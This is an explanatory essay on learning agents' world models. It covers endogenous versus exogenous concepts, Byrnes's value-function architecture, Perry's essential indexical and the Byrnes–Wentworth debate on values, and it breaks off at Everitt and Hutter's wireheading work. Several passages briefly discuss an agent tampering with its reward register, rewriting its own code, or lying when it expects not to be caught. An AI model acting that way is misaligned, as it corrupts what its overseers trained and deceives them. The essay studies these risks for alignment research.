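# Endogenous and exogenous concepts in an agent's world model, and when an agent can value its own value function or planner

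## The parts of a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error, guided by a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Over time the agent may form concepts of things around it, such as a football or the dock where it charges its battery. It may also form concepts of its own workings, such as its habits, the reward it receives, and the way it makes plans. An *exogenous concept* stands for something outside the agent's own decision and learning machinery, while an *endogenous concept* stands for a part of that machinery. These two names are only convenient labels, and the literature uses other words for the distinction.

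The distinction matters because agents of this sort come to want things through their concepts. An agent with a concept of its own reward might come to want reward, and one with a concept of how it judges plans might come to want to preserve that way of judging. Whether either happens depends a good deal on which parts the agent has and what each part takes as input.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes those parts in detail in *My AGI Threat Model* (2021) and again later in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the breadth of a human mind, and RL is reinforcement learning.) Byrnes thinks people may well build AGI this way, largely because he thinks the human brain already works more or less like this. In *A case for AGI safety research far in advance* (2021), he calls it the architecture he finds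 most plausible. The account is still useful to readers who doubt the claim about brains, because engineers already build systems from very similar parts.

### A household robot

A hypothetical household robot loads the dishwasher, sweeps the kitchen floor, folds the laundry and waters the plants. Each time it completes one of these jobs, a checking program issues 10 points, and the robot's computer writes that number into a register, a small fixed slot in its memory. The register holds zero the rest of the time.

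The checking program is the robot's *reward function*, the process that computes reward. The number it outputs at a given moment is the *reward signal*. The designers fixed the reward function before the robot first moved, and learning does not change it, but the robot has to learn everything else.

A learning agent's *world model* predicts what the agent will observe and what its actions will bring about, for example that a plate dropped on a stone floor will break. It consists of *concepts*, learned variables that stand for things, properties, events or processes. The *value function* scores thoughts, plans or states by the reward likely to follow. Byrnes often writes of an agent's "desires", by which he means that the value function scores one option higher than another. The *planner* proposes courses of action, uses the world model to predict their results, and picks the actions that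 the value function scores highly.

In Byrnes's account, programmers write these as separate components in the source code. An engineer can find where the value function is stored in memory, even if nobody can interpret what it has learned.

The robot can't query its reward function about an imagined scene, such as laundry that is folded but still damp. It has to fold some damp laundry and see whether it gets points. Byrnes gives the human example of someone who expects not to enjoy a film the second time but likes it even more.

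A commenter under the 2021 threat-model post argued that designers should give an agent direct access to its reward function because having the agent learn it is risky, but admitted that writing the function by hand is risky too. Byrnes replied that such access doesn't help an agent much in a complicated world. To work out how much reward a plan will earn, the agent must still predict whatever the reward function responds to, such as whether a person will be pleased with the result.

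So the agent learns a stand-in, a *reward model* that predicts the reward at each step. Byrnes wants this alongside the value function so that the agent can interpret changes in value. Suppose the robot imagines shutting the dishwasher door, and the value score drops sharply at that moment. Without a reward model, the robot can't tell whether its value function is inconsistent or whether it has collected its 10 points and has less reward still ahead.

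Published systems have most of these parts. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes an agent in the Dreamer family that first learns a world model from video, then learns a reward model and a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. After that, it practises entirely inside the world model, using a value function to estimate the reward that would come after each imagined sequence ends. Dreamer uses these imagined futures to train its policy, whereas Byrnes's planner uses imagined futures to decide what to do next.

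*Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) points out that an agent may learn to predict a state without learning how much reward the state leads to. The paper's method therefore first fits the value function to real experience, with the world model and policy frozen, and only then uses it to improve the agent's behaviour.

### One update, worked through

Byrnes assumes that the value function learns by some generalization of temporal-difference learning, a standard method that compares two forecasts from neighbouring moments. At its centre is this quantity:

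δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation at one moment, s′ is the situation a moment later, and r is the reward that arrives between them. V(s) is the value function's forecast of all the reward still to come from s. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. r + γV(s′) forecasts the same total as V(s), but with better information, because the agent has now seen r and s′. The difference δ between the two forecasts is the temporal-difference error. A *reward prediction error* is the difference between the reward that came and the reward the agent predicted, and the temporal-difference error is the form it takes when forecasts reach past the next moment.

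Suppose the robot holds the last dirty plate over the dishwasher, and V(s) = 6. It puts the plate in, shuts the door and receives r = 10. The other jobs are still some way off, so V(s′) = 2. With γ = 0.9:

δ = 10 + 0.9 × 2 − 6 = 5.8

The outcome was better than forecast, so the rule raises V(s) by a small fraction of the error. This fraction is called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new V(s) is 6 + 0.1 × 5.8 = 6.58. If the checking program had given no reward, δ would have been 0 + 1.8 − 6 = −4.2, and V(s) would have dropped to 5.58.

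The next evening the robot is carrying plates from the table, a situation with a value of 5. It reaches the dishwasher and no reward arrives, but the dishwasher situation is now worth 6.58. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 6.58 − 5, or about 0.92, and the value of carrying plates goes up to about 5.09. Value thus spreads backwards from the rewarded moment to the steps that lead up to it. If V(s′) stays at 2, the error at the rewarded step falls to zero once V(s) reaches 11.8, and the reward for a loaded dishwasher no longer changes V(s).

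Dreamer-style agents apply the same arithmetic to imagined experience. The training target in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blends forecasts over many imagined steps, and a setting λ controls the blend. When λ = 0, the target is the predicted reward plus γ times the value of the next imagined state.

Byrnes pictures the updating rule as a separate routine, which he calls a demon, that edits the agent's desires. If a scenario has 10 points of desire but −5 points of reward arrive, the routine edits the desires to shrink the discrepancy. It has no understanding of the world or of what the desires mean, so it relies on rules of thumb for *credit assignment*, which determines which concepts gain or lose value. The agent and the routine together form a system that at least roughly maximizes reward, but the agent on its own plans according to whatever desires the edits so far have left it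 with.

Byrnes also assumes that the editing continues after deployment. If an agent hears in conversation that it can differentiate both sides of an equation, it has to learn when this trick helps, which requires its value function to score an idea that did not exist when training began. The value function must also score new subgoals. If a better microscope has a high value, and the planner finds that a smaller laser would make one possible, then the smaller laser needs a high value too.

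The commenter found continual learning implausible because the field was moving towards one big round of training in advance. Byrnes granted that many reasonable people share this view. Later work has included both approaches. The 2025 Dreamer agent can improve without new contact with the environment, while the 2026 vision-language agent alternates between practice in imagination and new experience. The assumption of continual learning matters for endogenous concepts because an agent may well form them late. If the value function has stopped changing by then, a new concept's score can come only from its similarity to older concepts.

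### What each function takes as input

Designers can choose almost anything as the input to the reward function, such as the state of a button on a remote control, or camera and microphone data processed by a trained classifier. The robot's checking program might weigh the dishwasher rack and test whether the door is shut, without any representation of a plate. The value function, by contrast, takes the concepts in the world model as its input.

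*My AGI Threat Model* illustrates this with football. A person who likes football has a learned concept of football, and the liking attaches to that concept. A sensory pattern the person has never conceived of might turn out to be rewarding if it occurred, but the person cannot like it yet or plan to bring it about. The robot is in the same position if a fault in its checking program awards points whenever the cat sits on the dishwasher rack. Until the robot has a concept of that event, it will not go looking for the cat, however many points are available.

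The value function can also score thoughts that the reward function has no means of evaluating. A person can like or dislike the idea that the universe is infinite, or the idea of surgery on their own brainstem to change what they find rewarding, but the brain's detectors for pain and tasty food do not respond to either idea. The surgery example involves an endogenous concept, since it is a thought about one's own reward function. Byrnes allows that a reward function could in principle inspect and grade the agent's thoughts, but it would then presumably be an AGI itself.

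The commenter doubted that a neural network would store a separate value for each concept, and thought it more natural for value to be one more output of the network, or a function of its whole internal state. Byrnes accepted this and made a weaker claim instead, that "she is differentiating both sides of the equation" could score differently from "she is writing down a bunch of funny symbols" even when the camera input is identical. This is enough for the football argument, which only needs the score to depend on how the agent conceives of what it sees.

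Another commenter pointed out that deliberation can extend what the value function covers. Someone who has never heard of football but has played some other sport can imagine a new game and form an opinion of it on the spot. The commenter was unsure how few starting concepts would be enough, or whether the question is even well defined. Byrnes strongly agreed, and added that this makes the problem hard in another way. An agent can want only what it can conceive of, but that includes a great deal it has never encountered, so a designer cannot use a list of its past experiences to determine what it might come to want.

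### Solving the problem that the reward function sets

Byrnes at first concluded from the difference in inputs that the value function will differ from the reward function, and he treated this as a failure of alignment. The commenter objected that nobody wants the two to be equal, because reward covers only the present moment while value also includes what follows. The commenter's example was a playground slide. In a version with made-up figures, the reward at each moment is the agent's height in metres. At the top of the slide, 3 metres up and about to slip, the agent gets a reward of 3 and then nothing, so the value is 3. On a step 1 metre high, where it can stay for good, the reward is only 1, but with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 the value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. A value function that copied the reward function would send the agent up the slide, even though staying on the step earns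 more reward over time.

What the value function should do is solve the problem that the reward function and the world set between them. The condition for a solution is the Bellman equation, which MIT's *Value Functions* gives in this form:

Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′)

Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. R(s, a) is the immediate reward, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of ending up in s′, and the sum runs over all possible next situations. V\*(s) is the largest Q\* of any action available in s, and the best policy always takes an action with that value. If an agent follows this policy, a value function that satisfies the equation has a temporal-difference error of zero on average.

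Byrnes conceded the point and revised the post, which now compares the value function with the sum of the reward function. A comment under *My AGI Threat Model* contains a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research. The summary gives the correct version of the test, which is whether the value function accurately represents the agent's expected long-term reward.

The concession leaves a narrower worry. The equation has a definite solution, but a learning agent sees only the rewards from situations it has been in, and many value functions fit those rewards equally well. Byrnes's example is a penalty for lying. If every lie so far has been caught, a value function that scores lying low and one that scores getting caught low have given the same scores in every case. They differ only when the agent sees a chance to lie undetected.

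### Learners with no planner in the code

Many reinforcement learners have neither a world model nor a planner in their code. These *model-free* agents adjust their behaviour directly in response to reward. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* contrasts them with Byrnes's agent, which definitely plans because somebody programmed it to. Planning may or may not arise in a model-free agent, depending on the details of the network, and if it does, its goal may not match the reward.

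Planning can arise in a model-free agent. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied DRC, a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They probed the network's internal activity for concepts relevant to planning and examined how plans formed. They then intervened on the plans and confirmed that these affected what the agent did. The agent's planning closely resembled a search that works forwards from the current position and backwards from the goal in parallel. The plans emerged during training along with an ability to benefit from extra computing time.

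An agent can have a planner even if its code doesn't include one, but that planner is much harder to find. An engineer can point to the household robot's planner in memory, while Bush and colleagues needed probes and interventions to show that DRC had one. Anyone who claims that a model-free agent has a concept of its own planner would first need this kind of evidence that the planner exists.

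## Concepts of outside things and concepts of the agent's own workings

A concept is endogenous if it stands for part of the agent's decision and learning machinery, and exogenous otherwise. This machinery includes the agent's planner, desires, habits of action, value function and reward signal, but not its body. The concept of a football is therefore exogenous, and the concept of the planner is endogenous.

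That settles footballs and planners. It is less obvious what to do with hunger, or with a taste for sweets, and two tests help.

### Two tests

The first test is whether the thing a concept stands for would change if an engineer changed only the agent's learned parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The second is whether the thing would change just because the agent came to believe something new about it. Both tests apply to the moment before the agent acts. Otherwise nearly everything would pass, because new parameters or beliefs might lead the agent to act on the thing, for example by kicking the football.

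| What the concept stands for | Do new parameters change it? | Can a belief about it change it? | Kind of concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A football | No | No | Exogenous |
| The agent's arm | No | No | Exogenous |
| Its hunger | In part | Sometimes | Borderline |
| Its habit of eating sweets | Yes | Sometimes | Endogenous |
| Its reward register | No | No | Endogenous, though it fails both tests |
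| Its value function | Yes | Its scores, but not its parameters | Endogenous |
| Another agent's desires | No | No | Exogenous, with one odd exception |

The arm is a useful example because it is part of the agent, but the concept of it is still exogenous. A robot's gripper stays the same length whatever the robot learns, and believing that an arm is broken does not break it.

Hunger is a borderline case because the word covers several things. An empty stomach, or a robot's flat battery, is a condition of the body, and changing the agent's parameters leaves it as it was. The pull towards food consists of the high scores that the value function gives to plans ending in a meal, so it changes with the parameters. It can also change with belief, since someone who thinks lunch is due may start to feel hungry. If an agent has a single concept for all of this, that concept is partly exogenous and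 partly endogenous.

A person's taste for sweets also has an innate part and a learned part. In *Endogenous Preferences*, the economist Samuel Bowles (1998) quotes psychologists who distinguish a few innate likings, including one for sweet tastes, from the likes and dislikes that adults have acquired. Evolution fixed the innate liking, so it belongs with the reward function. The habit of reaching for a toffee after dinner is learned, and it would be different if the person's parameters were different.

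Bowles also remarks that his enjoyment of ice cream may depend on his belief that it doesn't make him fat. Strictly, that belief is about ice cream, not his enjoyment of it. He takes a better example for the second test from the psychologist Leon Festinger. A factory worker who becomes a foreman has to give orders, which clashes with opinions he formed as a worker. Festinger expected him to adopt other foremen's opinions quite rapidly. If Festinger is right, a person's beliefs about his own conduct can change what he values.

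The second test gives different results for the value function and its output. Suppose the household robot's value function gives 4 points to the thought "watering the plants". The robot then comes to believe that it overrates this job, and its planner now produces the thought "watering the plants, which I overrate", which scores 3. The belief has changed the score but not the function, which would have given the second thought 3 points even before the robot formed the belief. The function's parameters change only if a reward prediction error follows.

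The reward register is the most awkward case. New parameters don't change the number in it, and neither does believing that it holds 10. The fixed checking program writes that number, so to the learned parts of the robot the register is as external as a football. It still belongs to the machinery because it drives the learning. If somebody forces a 10 into the register, the next update will tend to raise the value of whatever the robot was just doing, even if nothing useful happened in the kitchen. The tests detect the learned part of the machinery and miss the part that designers or evolution fixed. (The second test would come out differently for the kind of reward function that Byrnes allows in principle, one that reads and grades the agent's thoughts.)

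Another agent's desires are exogenous, even though the agent may think about them with the same general concept of wanting that it applies to itself. Byrnes describes this concept in *The Active Self*, part of a series of posts on how people intuitively picture their own minds. Someone who sees a person reach for a coffee can't predict the exact path of the hand but can predict that the person will drink the coffee. Byrnes suggests that a toddler learns this pattern from people and animals and then finds it again in its own mind. The distinction therefore applies to the complete thought, such as "she wants coffee" (exogenous) or "I want coffee" (endogenous).

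The exception is a pair of robots that run on one shared set of parameters. Retraining one immediately changes the other's desires, so under the first test, those desires count as the retrained robot's own. This is reasonable if the two are really one learner with two bodies, but less so if they are two agents that share parameters.

### Concepts in the wrong place

An agent can also be wrong about whether a concept refers to an outside thing or to its own workings. Someone who has a bad feeling whenever they think of capitalism might say "capitalism is bad" or "I hate capitalism". The first sentence puts the badness in the world and the second puts it in the speaker, but according to *The Active Self* both come from the speaker's own brain algorithms. Byrnes compares the badness to paint that people apply to things without noticing that they are doing so. By the first test, the badness is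 part of the person's own workings, because new parameters could remove it without changing capitalism.

The Active Self is Byrnes's name for the inner someone that most people take to be the source of their decisions. He argues that nothing in the brain corresponds to it. If he is right, the concept refers to nothing, so it is hard to classify under a definition based on reference. The simplest fix is to classify such a concept by what the agent takes it to be. The Active Self then counts as endogenous because the agent takes it to be part of its own workings, just as the ancient Greek concept of Zeus counts as exogenous although there was no Zeus.

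### A component and the concept of it

Byrnes holds that an agent's representation of its value function is different from the value function itself, just as its representation of its arm is different from the arm. Nobody confuses an arm with its representation, but the mistake is easier to make with a value function, because the function and its representation are both sets of learned numbers, possibly on the same chip.

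The household robot's self-model, the collection of its endogenous concepts, can differ from its actual workings. Suppose the self-model correctly predicts that the robot will load the dishwasher before doing any other job. An engineer then lowers the score that the actual value function gives to a loaded dishwasher. That evening the robot folds laundry instead, so the self-model's prediction is wrong. Next, the engineer restores the score and edits the self-model so that the robot believes it dislikes loading the dishwasher. The robot goes back to loading it anyway, because the planner uses the value function, not the robot's beliefs about the value function. The false belief can still affect what the robot says. If the owner asks which jobs it would do without being told, it will leave the dishwasher off the list.

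An agent can also use a component without having any concept of it. The robot uses its planner whenever it works out a route around the kitchen table. It uses a concept of its planner only if it has a thought such as "I plan slowly when the room is crowded". In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, Byrnes similarly distinguishes thinking about a tricky maths problem from thinking about oneself doing it. He supposes that fish and very young children have a value function but no model of it, while human adults have both.

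The separation also removes an apparent circularity. The value function can score a concept of itself without containing itself, because that concept is just one more variable to score. The concept can be as crude as "the sort of thing I go for". This assumes that the value function sits outside the world model, which John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, disputes.

### The robot that reads its own manual

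Suppose the household robot finds a service manual for one particular machine, unit 0417. The manual describes the machine's reward register, value function and planner in full. It also lists a known fault, which is that unit 0417 scores folding laundry far too highly. The robot reads, understands and believes all of this, but it doesn't know that it is unit 0417.

The robot now has a concept of unit 0417's value function. Under the definition, this concept is endogenous because it stands for part of the robot's own machinery, and it passes the first test. But the robot treats it as a concept of another machine. It might search the house for unit 0417 or warn the owner about it while continuing to fold laundry.

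In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry tells a story with the same structure. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was the shopper. He had correctly believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and straightened the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". The word "I" is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on who says it, or when or where. Perry calls it essential because replacing it with any other term leaves his change in behaviour unexplained. The belief "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which contains the indexical again.

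Perry's other examples suggest that a better manual wouldn't solve the robot's problem. He imagines a hiker who is lost in the wilderness he wrote a guidebook about. The hiker knows the best way out from Gilmore Lake but doesn't move, because he can't tell whether the lake in front of him is Gilmore Lake. Two lost campers who trust the same guidebook could believe all the same sentences in it and still disagree about where they are. Similarly, two robots could agree on every line of the manual and disagree about which of them is unit 0417.

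A description that fits only one individual isn't enough either. Perry supposes that he thinks of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi. Believing that this philosopher is making a mess will lead him to stop only if he also believes that he is that philosopher. The description might even be false of him, because he has shaved and gone to a different shop, and he could still correctly believe that he himself was making a mess.

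An agent can also point to itself without realising it. If there were a mirror at the end of the aisle, Perry might see his reflection, take it for another shopper and say, truly, "he is making a mess". He would be referring to himself, but he would speed up to catch the man he thought he saw. The robot might make the same mistake if it saw a machine labelled 0417 reflected in the oven door.

Perry's solution is to separate what someone believes from the state they are in when they believe it. Every shopper who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same kind of state, which leads each of them to check their own cart, although each believes something about a different person. Anyone can believe of Perry that he is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it by being in that state. Similarly, an endogenous concept has to refer to the agent's own machinery. For the agent to treat that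 machinery as its own, it must also be in the state it would express by saying "this is my value function". The manual can give the robot a concept that refers to its own machinery without putting the robot in that state.

Perry (2023), in *On Knowing Who I Am*, retells an example of the same gap from the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda. A soldier performs heroic deeds in a battle and then suffers an injury that erases his memory. He could study the hero's deeds for years, and become the leading authority on them, without learning that he was the hero.

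The robot doesn't necessarily need an inner word for "I". Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, says he never claimed that an agent needs one. A man in a bar who sees a waiter put down a full mug of beer learns that there is beer in front of him, and he reaches for it. He doesn't first have to work out who he is, because what he sees from where he sits is always about his own surroundings. Perry adds that interoception (sensing one's own body) and introspection are normally ways for an agent to know about itself.

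So how the robot gets the information matters. If the designers ran a wire from the robot's reward register to one of its sensors, the readings on that sensor would always concern its own register, and it could learn to predict and use them without ever identifying itself as unit 0417. The manual describes the same register, but as far as the robot can tell, it could be about any machine. A robot with both sources might notice that the manual's account of unit 0417 predicts the readings on its own sensor, and conclude that it is unit 0417.

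### Desires and planners in a Cartesian world model

The post *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* sets out a formal scheme for what an agent might model and value. The scheme starts with the assumption of a clean boundary between agent and environment, like the one Descartes drew between mind and matter. It has four types of thing: environmental states outside the boundary, internal states inside it, actions that cross it outward, and observations that cross it inward.

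Four maps connect them. Suppose the environment is in state e, with a dirty plate in the robot's gripper, and the robot is in internal state i. One round then goes as follows:

- *decide* takes i and gives an action a, such as putting the plate in the rack.
- *execute* takes e and a and gives the next environmental state e′, with the plate in the rack.
- *observe* takes e′ and a and gives an observation o, such as a camera image.
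- *orient* takes o and i and gives the next internal state i′, which now includes a memory of the plate in the rack.

The planner and habits both fall under *decide*. The post's example of this map is an agent that plans by maximizing a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, over a world model. The post also describes people with weak wills as planning in some internal states and acting habitually in others, so in the habitual states *decide* returns an action without any search.

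Desires are harder to place. If they never changed, they could be written into *decide*. But a learning agent's desires do change, so its value function must be stored in the internal state and the rule that updates it must be part of *orient*. The post allows for this by describing a decision procedure that reads its utility function from the agent's internal state. The scheme has no separate place for the reward signal, because it starts from a standard model of decision-making and removes the reward function. The household robot's register would be part of the internal state.

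The scheme can then sort agents by what they value. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible values environmental states, while one that puts wires in its own brain to feel good values internal states. The post calls an agent *structural* if it values the maps themselves, for instance if it wants to be the kind of agent that decides in a certain way. Valuing one's own desires would thus count as valuing internal states, and valuing one's own planner as valuing *decide*. An agent that only chooses among versions of *decide* cannot affect the other three maps, so it has no use for preferences about them. An agent that chooses ordinary actions for their consequences is less limited, since it might rewrite its own source code if it cares about *orient*.

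Behaviour alone rarely reveals which type of concept an agent values. In the post's example, Alice refuses to enter a perfect virtual-reality simulation. The natural explanation is that she cares about the real world, but she might care only about her observations and intensely dislike the observation of entering the simulator. The second explanation is more complicated, but it also fits everything she does. To show that an agent values its own machinery, someone would need to look inside the agent, or at least argue that the alternative explanations are much more complicated.

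The boundary is an idealization, as the post acknowledges. *Embedded Agency* (Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) points out that traditional models of rational action treat the agent as if it acted on its environment from outside, so it doesn't need to reason about itself or its internal parts. The paper calls such agents "dualistic". Its example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that performs reasonably well in any computable environment but is not itself computable, so it could not exist inside one.

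Another reason the reward register is hard to classify is that a real robot is a physical object, like everything else in the kitchen. The formal scheme treats the register as internal state, but it is also a chip behind a panel that the robot could open with a screwdriver. As a chip, the register is part of the environment, and the robot can act on it through *execute*, just as it can act on a plate.

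### Other technical meanings of the two words

Reinforcement learning already has a use for "exogenous" and "endogenous", and it cuts across the one here. It concerns what the agent's actions can affect. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, divide the state of a decision problem into a part x and a part e. The part x is exogenous if the probabilities of what happens next factor like this:

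P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) P(e′ | x, e, a)

The next value x′ of the exogenous part depends only on its present value x, not on the action a or the endogenous part e. One example is a mobile phone network. A controller can adjust the network's settings, but news events and traffic accidents change how many people try to make calls, which makes it hard to tell whether a new setting helped. If the reward is the sum of an exogenous part and an endogenous part, the learner can ignore the exogenous part, because any policy that is optimal for the endogenous part is also optimal for the whole problem.

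*Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter version of the distinction. In its example, an agent with a camera walks beside a pond. The agent's position on the path is endogenous, while the ducks and the changing light are exogenous. The ducks don't affect the agent's position either, whereas Dietterich and colleagues let the exogenous part influence the endogenous one.

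The usage is still current. In an example from *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a shop's stock is endogenous and customer demand is exogenous. If the shop has 5 boxes, orders 10 more and then meets a demand for 12, it has 3 left. Because its orders don't affect demand, the shop can replay one record of past demand to work out how any other ordering policy would have done. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) uses the same structure to prove that an agent can learn faster when its actions affect only some of the state.

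The same thing can be endogenous under one use of the terms and exogenous under the other. A football is an endogenous state variable for a robot that can kick it, but the robot's concept of it is exogenous. The checking program is an exogenous part of the world if the robot's actions cannot alter it, but the robot's concept of it is endogenous.

Economists apply the terms "exogenous" and "endogenous" to preferences. A theory with exogenous preferences takes people's wants as given and predicts what they will buy. Bowles traces this assumption to Thomas Hobbes, who asked his readers to imagine men springing out of the earth fully grown, like mushrooms. If preferences are endogenous, markets and other institutions help shape them. In *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences*, for instance, people's attitudes to risk depend on how much market risk they have been exposed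 to.

Economists call a preference endogenous or exogenous according to where it came from, regardless of whose it is. A man's inborn liking for sugar is exogenous to an economist because no market produced it, but his concept of that liking is endogenous because the liking is his own. If his neighbour has acquired a taste for expensive wine at work, the economist would call her preference endogenous, while the man's concept of it is exogenous because the preference is hers.

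## Whether the value function lies inside the world model

Byrnes keeps the value function separate from the world model. In *The technical alignment problem*, part of his series on brain-like AGI, he uses "valence" for the score a plan receives. Wentworth thinks values are inside the world model. In his view, the brain models where its rewards come from, and a person's values are a variable in that model that the person has to estimate. The two argued about this in the comments under Wentworth's *What Is the Alignment Problem?* (2025). Whether values are inside the world model affects how early an agent can have a concept of them.

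### Values as something to estimate

Wentworth starts from three observations about people. Reward shapes what they value over a lifetime, roughly as it trains a reinforcement learner. Yet most people don't pursue reward for its own sake, and most avoid heroin. People also value things that didn't exist when humans evolved, such as sports cars, so evolution can't have supplied a complete list of what to value.

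Wentworth knows of only one type of model that fits all three observations. In such a model, the brain treats reward as evidence. If rewards tend to arrive around sports cars, and nothing else the person values accounts for them, the brain explains the rewards by supposing that sports cars are valuable. Value is then a latent variable, one the brain infers from data and never observes directly.

In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), Wentworth and David Lorell defend this partly by pointing to how people talk. Someone who tries a thing and finds it dull will say that they only thought they wanted it, which sounds like correcting a belief. This is fairly weak evidence about brains, because people also talk as if someone inside them made their decisions, and Byrnes argues that no such thing exists.

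Their main example is a person eating escamoles for the first time. The taste is rewarding, so the person raises their estimate of the dish's value. Then they are told that escamoles are ant larvae, picture the larvae squirming, feel disgust, and lower the estimate. Next they hear that the dish is very healthy, and they raise the estimate again without any new reward, because they already value health. Finally they realize that they would feel disgust at eating insects whatever their values were, so the disgust is weak evidence about their values, and they undo part of the earlier reduction. Statisticians call this last step explaining away. When one cause is enough to account for an observation, the observation gives less support to other possible causes.

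If people estimate their values, those estimates should be right or wrong about something. Wentworth and Lorell's *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024) compares a person's values to a fictional character. A reader can learn things about Harry Potter, and be mistaken about him, although he doesn't exist. Similarly, a person has values to the extent that one consistent set of valuations accounts for the rewards their brain receives. Wentworth and Lorell accept that no such set might exist for some person, who would then have no values in this sense.

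In a comment on the 2025 post, Wentworth adds that the mind contains only an estimate of the true value function, not the function itself. He explains this elsewhere using the temperature of a gas. Even someone who knew the speed of every particle would be slightly unsure of the temperature, because temperature is a variable in the model of the gas, not another particle to measure.

This view distinguishes real changes in a person's values from corrected estimates of them. Wentworth and Lorell count ageing and pregnancy as causing real changes, because the body starts to send different rewards. Someone who thinks they want power, and then finds that they are too squeamish to tread on other people to get it, has only corrected an estimate of their values. Wentworth expects most apparent changes in values to be corrections like this one. He concedes that this is hard to check by asking people,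 because most don't keep track of the difference.

### Which variable drives decisions

Byrnes at first thought Wentworth was describing the architecture Byrnes favours. Wentworth replied that this leaves out a layer. He agrees that there is a fixed reward function, but in his account the brain learns a model of that function, and values are only one part of the model. The rest of the model can represent other causes of reward, such as heroin acting directly on the reward system regardless of what the person values.

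Byrnes objected that some component of the agent has to drive its decisions, and that it should be almost a tautology that the agent does what this component scores highly. In his architecture, the value function drives decisions because of how it is connected to the planner. If the value function is instead a variable in the world model, something must mark it as the one that drives decisions. Byrnes asked why that variable would be marked and not another, and what happens if no variable in the world model fits the role.

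After a month of learning, the household robot's world model might have variables for clean plates, the cat's location and the owner's mood, and all three might help predict reward. But the designers have to connect the planner to something before the robot is switched on, when none of these variables exists. They can't know which one will come to resemble the robot's values, or whether any will.

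Wentworth replied that he still has many questions about this. His best guess is that the part of the world model dealing with values has a good deal of built-in structure, though he doesn't know the details. That would make it more rigid than the rest of the world model, but it could still cope when the concepts in the rest change, because it assigns values to whatever concepts are there.

This reply deals with both of Byrnes's questions, because designers or evolution can connect structure that exists before learning begins to decisions. It also brings Wentworth's model much closer to Byrnes's. The built-in part takes concepts as input, learns what value to assign them and has a fixed connection to decisions, which is very nearly what Byrnes means by a value function. Byrnes also claims that in humans the world model is in the cortex and the value function is in the striatum, a structure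 deeper in the brain. Anatomy can't settle the dispute while the two men use "value function" for different things, since Wentworth's true value function has no location.

### Declining heroin

Suppose a woman believes that heroin would be more rewarding than anything she has ever done, and she turns it down. Wentworth can account for this through explaining away. Suppose she is initially 10% confident that she values the experience and, independently, 10% confident that the drug would force a rush of reward on anyone. Either would be enough to produce a rush, and nothing else would. If she tried the drug and felt the rush, her confidence that she values the experience would rise to 0.1 / 0.19, or about 53%. But if she already knew that the drug forces a rush on everyone, the rush would be no evidence about her values, and her confidence would stay at 10%. She can therefore predict an enormous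 reward and still turn the drug down because she doubts that she values the experience.

Byrnes's explanation does not require an estimate of values. The woman's belief about reward is in her world model, but her value function produces the score that decides what she does. If she has never taken heroin, no reward has yet trained that function to score it highly. Believing that a plan leads to reward raises the plan's score only if the value function already scores the idea of reward highly, which it doesn't necessarily do.

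Byrnes also distinguishes two thoughts that the value function can score, one about a thing and one about oneself pursuing it. In the comments on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, he applies this to drugs. Some users say that a drug is awesome and that they want it, while others say that it is hacking their reward system. Byrnes thinks they differ because the first group likes the thought of themselves pursuing the drug and the second group doesn't.

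This reverses Wentworth's order of explanation. Wentworth says the woman doesn't count the rush as evidence of value because she sees that the drug interferes with her rewards. Byrnes says she thinks of the drug's pull as an intrusion from outside because she dislikes the idea of being someone who takes heroin, perhaps for social reasons. He compares this to an allergy pill that makes someone drowsy. They may resist the sleepiness at first as a side effect, then decide that they don't care about finishing their work and go to bed. They now treat the sleepiness as what they want, even though the pill is still affecting their brain.

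Wentworth thought most of this was compatible with his model. The world model contains a self-model, so a person could represent heroin, and themselves pursuing heroin, as having different values. That seems right, but it doesn't explain the enthusiast who knows exactly how the drug works and says they value it anyway. Wentworth could say that this person has other evidence or began with a higher estimate. Byrnes's account explains the case more easily, because on his view knowing how the drug works doesn't by itself lower any score.

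A commenter raised a similar case in response to a post claiming that "reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values". The case was a sadist who enjoys hurting people but avoids doing it. The commenter suggested that the sadist has two values, one of which outweighs the other. A co-author replied that they had meant explaining away, not a trade-off. If the sadist is sure that the pleasure is hardcoded, the pleasure is poor evidence that they value causing pain. The commenter's version is closer to Byrnes's, since in both the pull is real and something else overrides it.

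### Why treating reward as evidence is not enough

Wentworth credits the formal version of his model to Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent uses reward to learn an unknown utility function u, which gives the true worth of each state of the world. The agent has two sets of beliefs. B(r | s) is the probability that it will observe reward r in state s, and C(u) is its probability that u is the true utility function. The value of an action a is:

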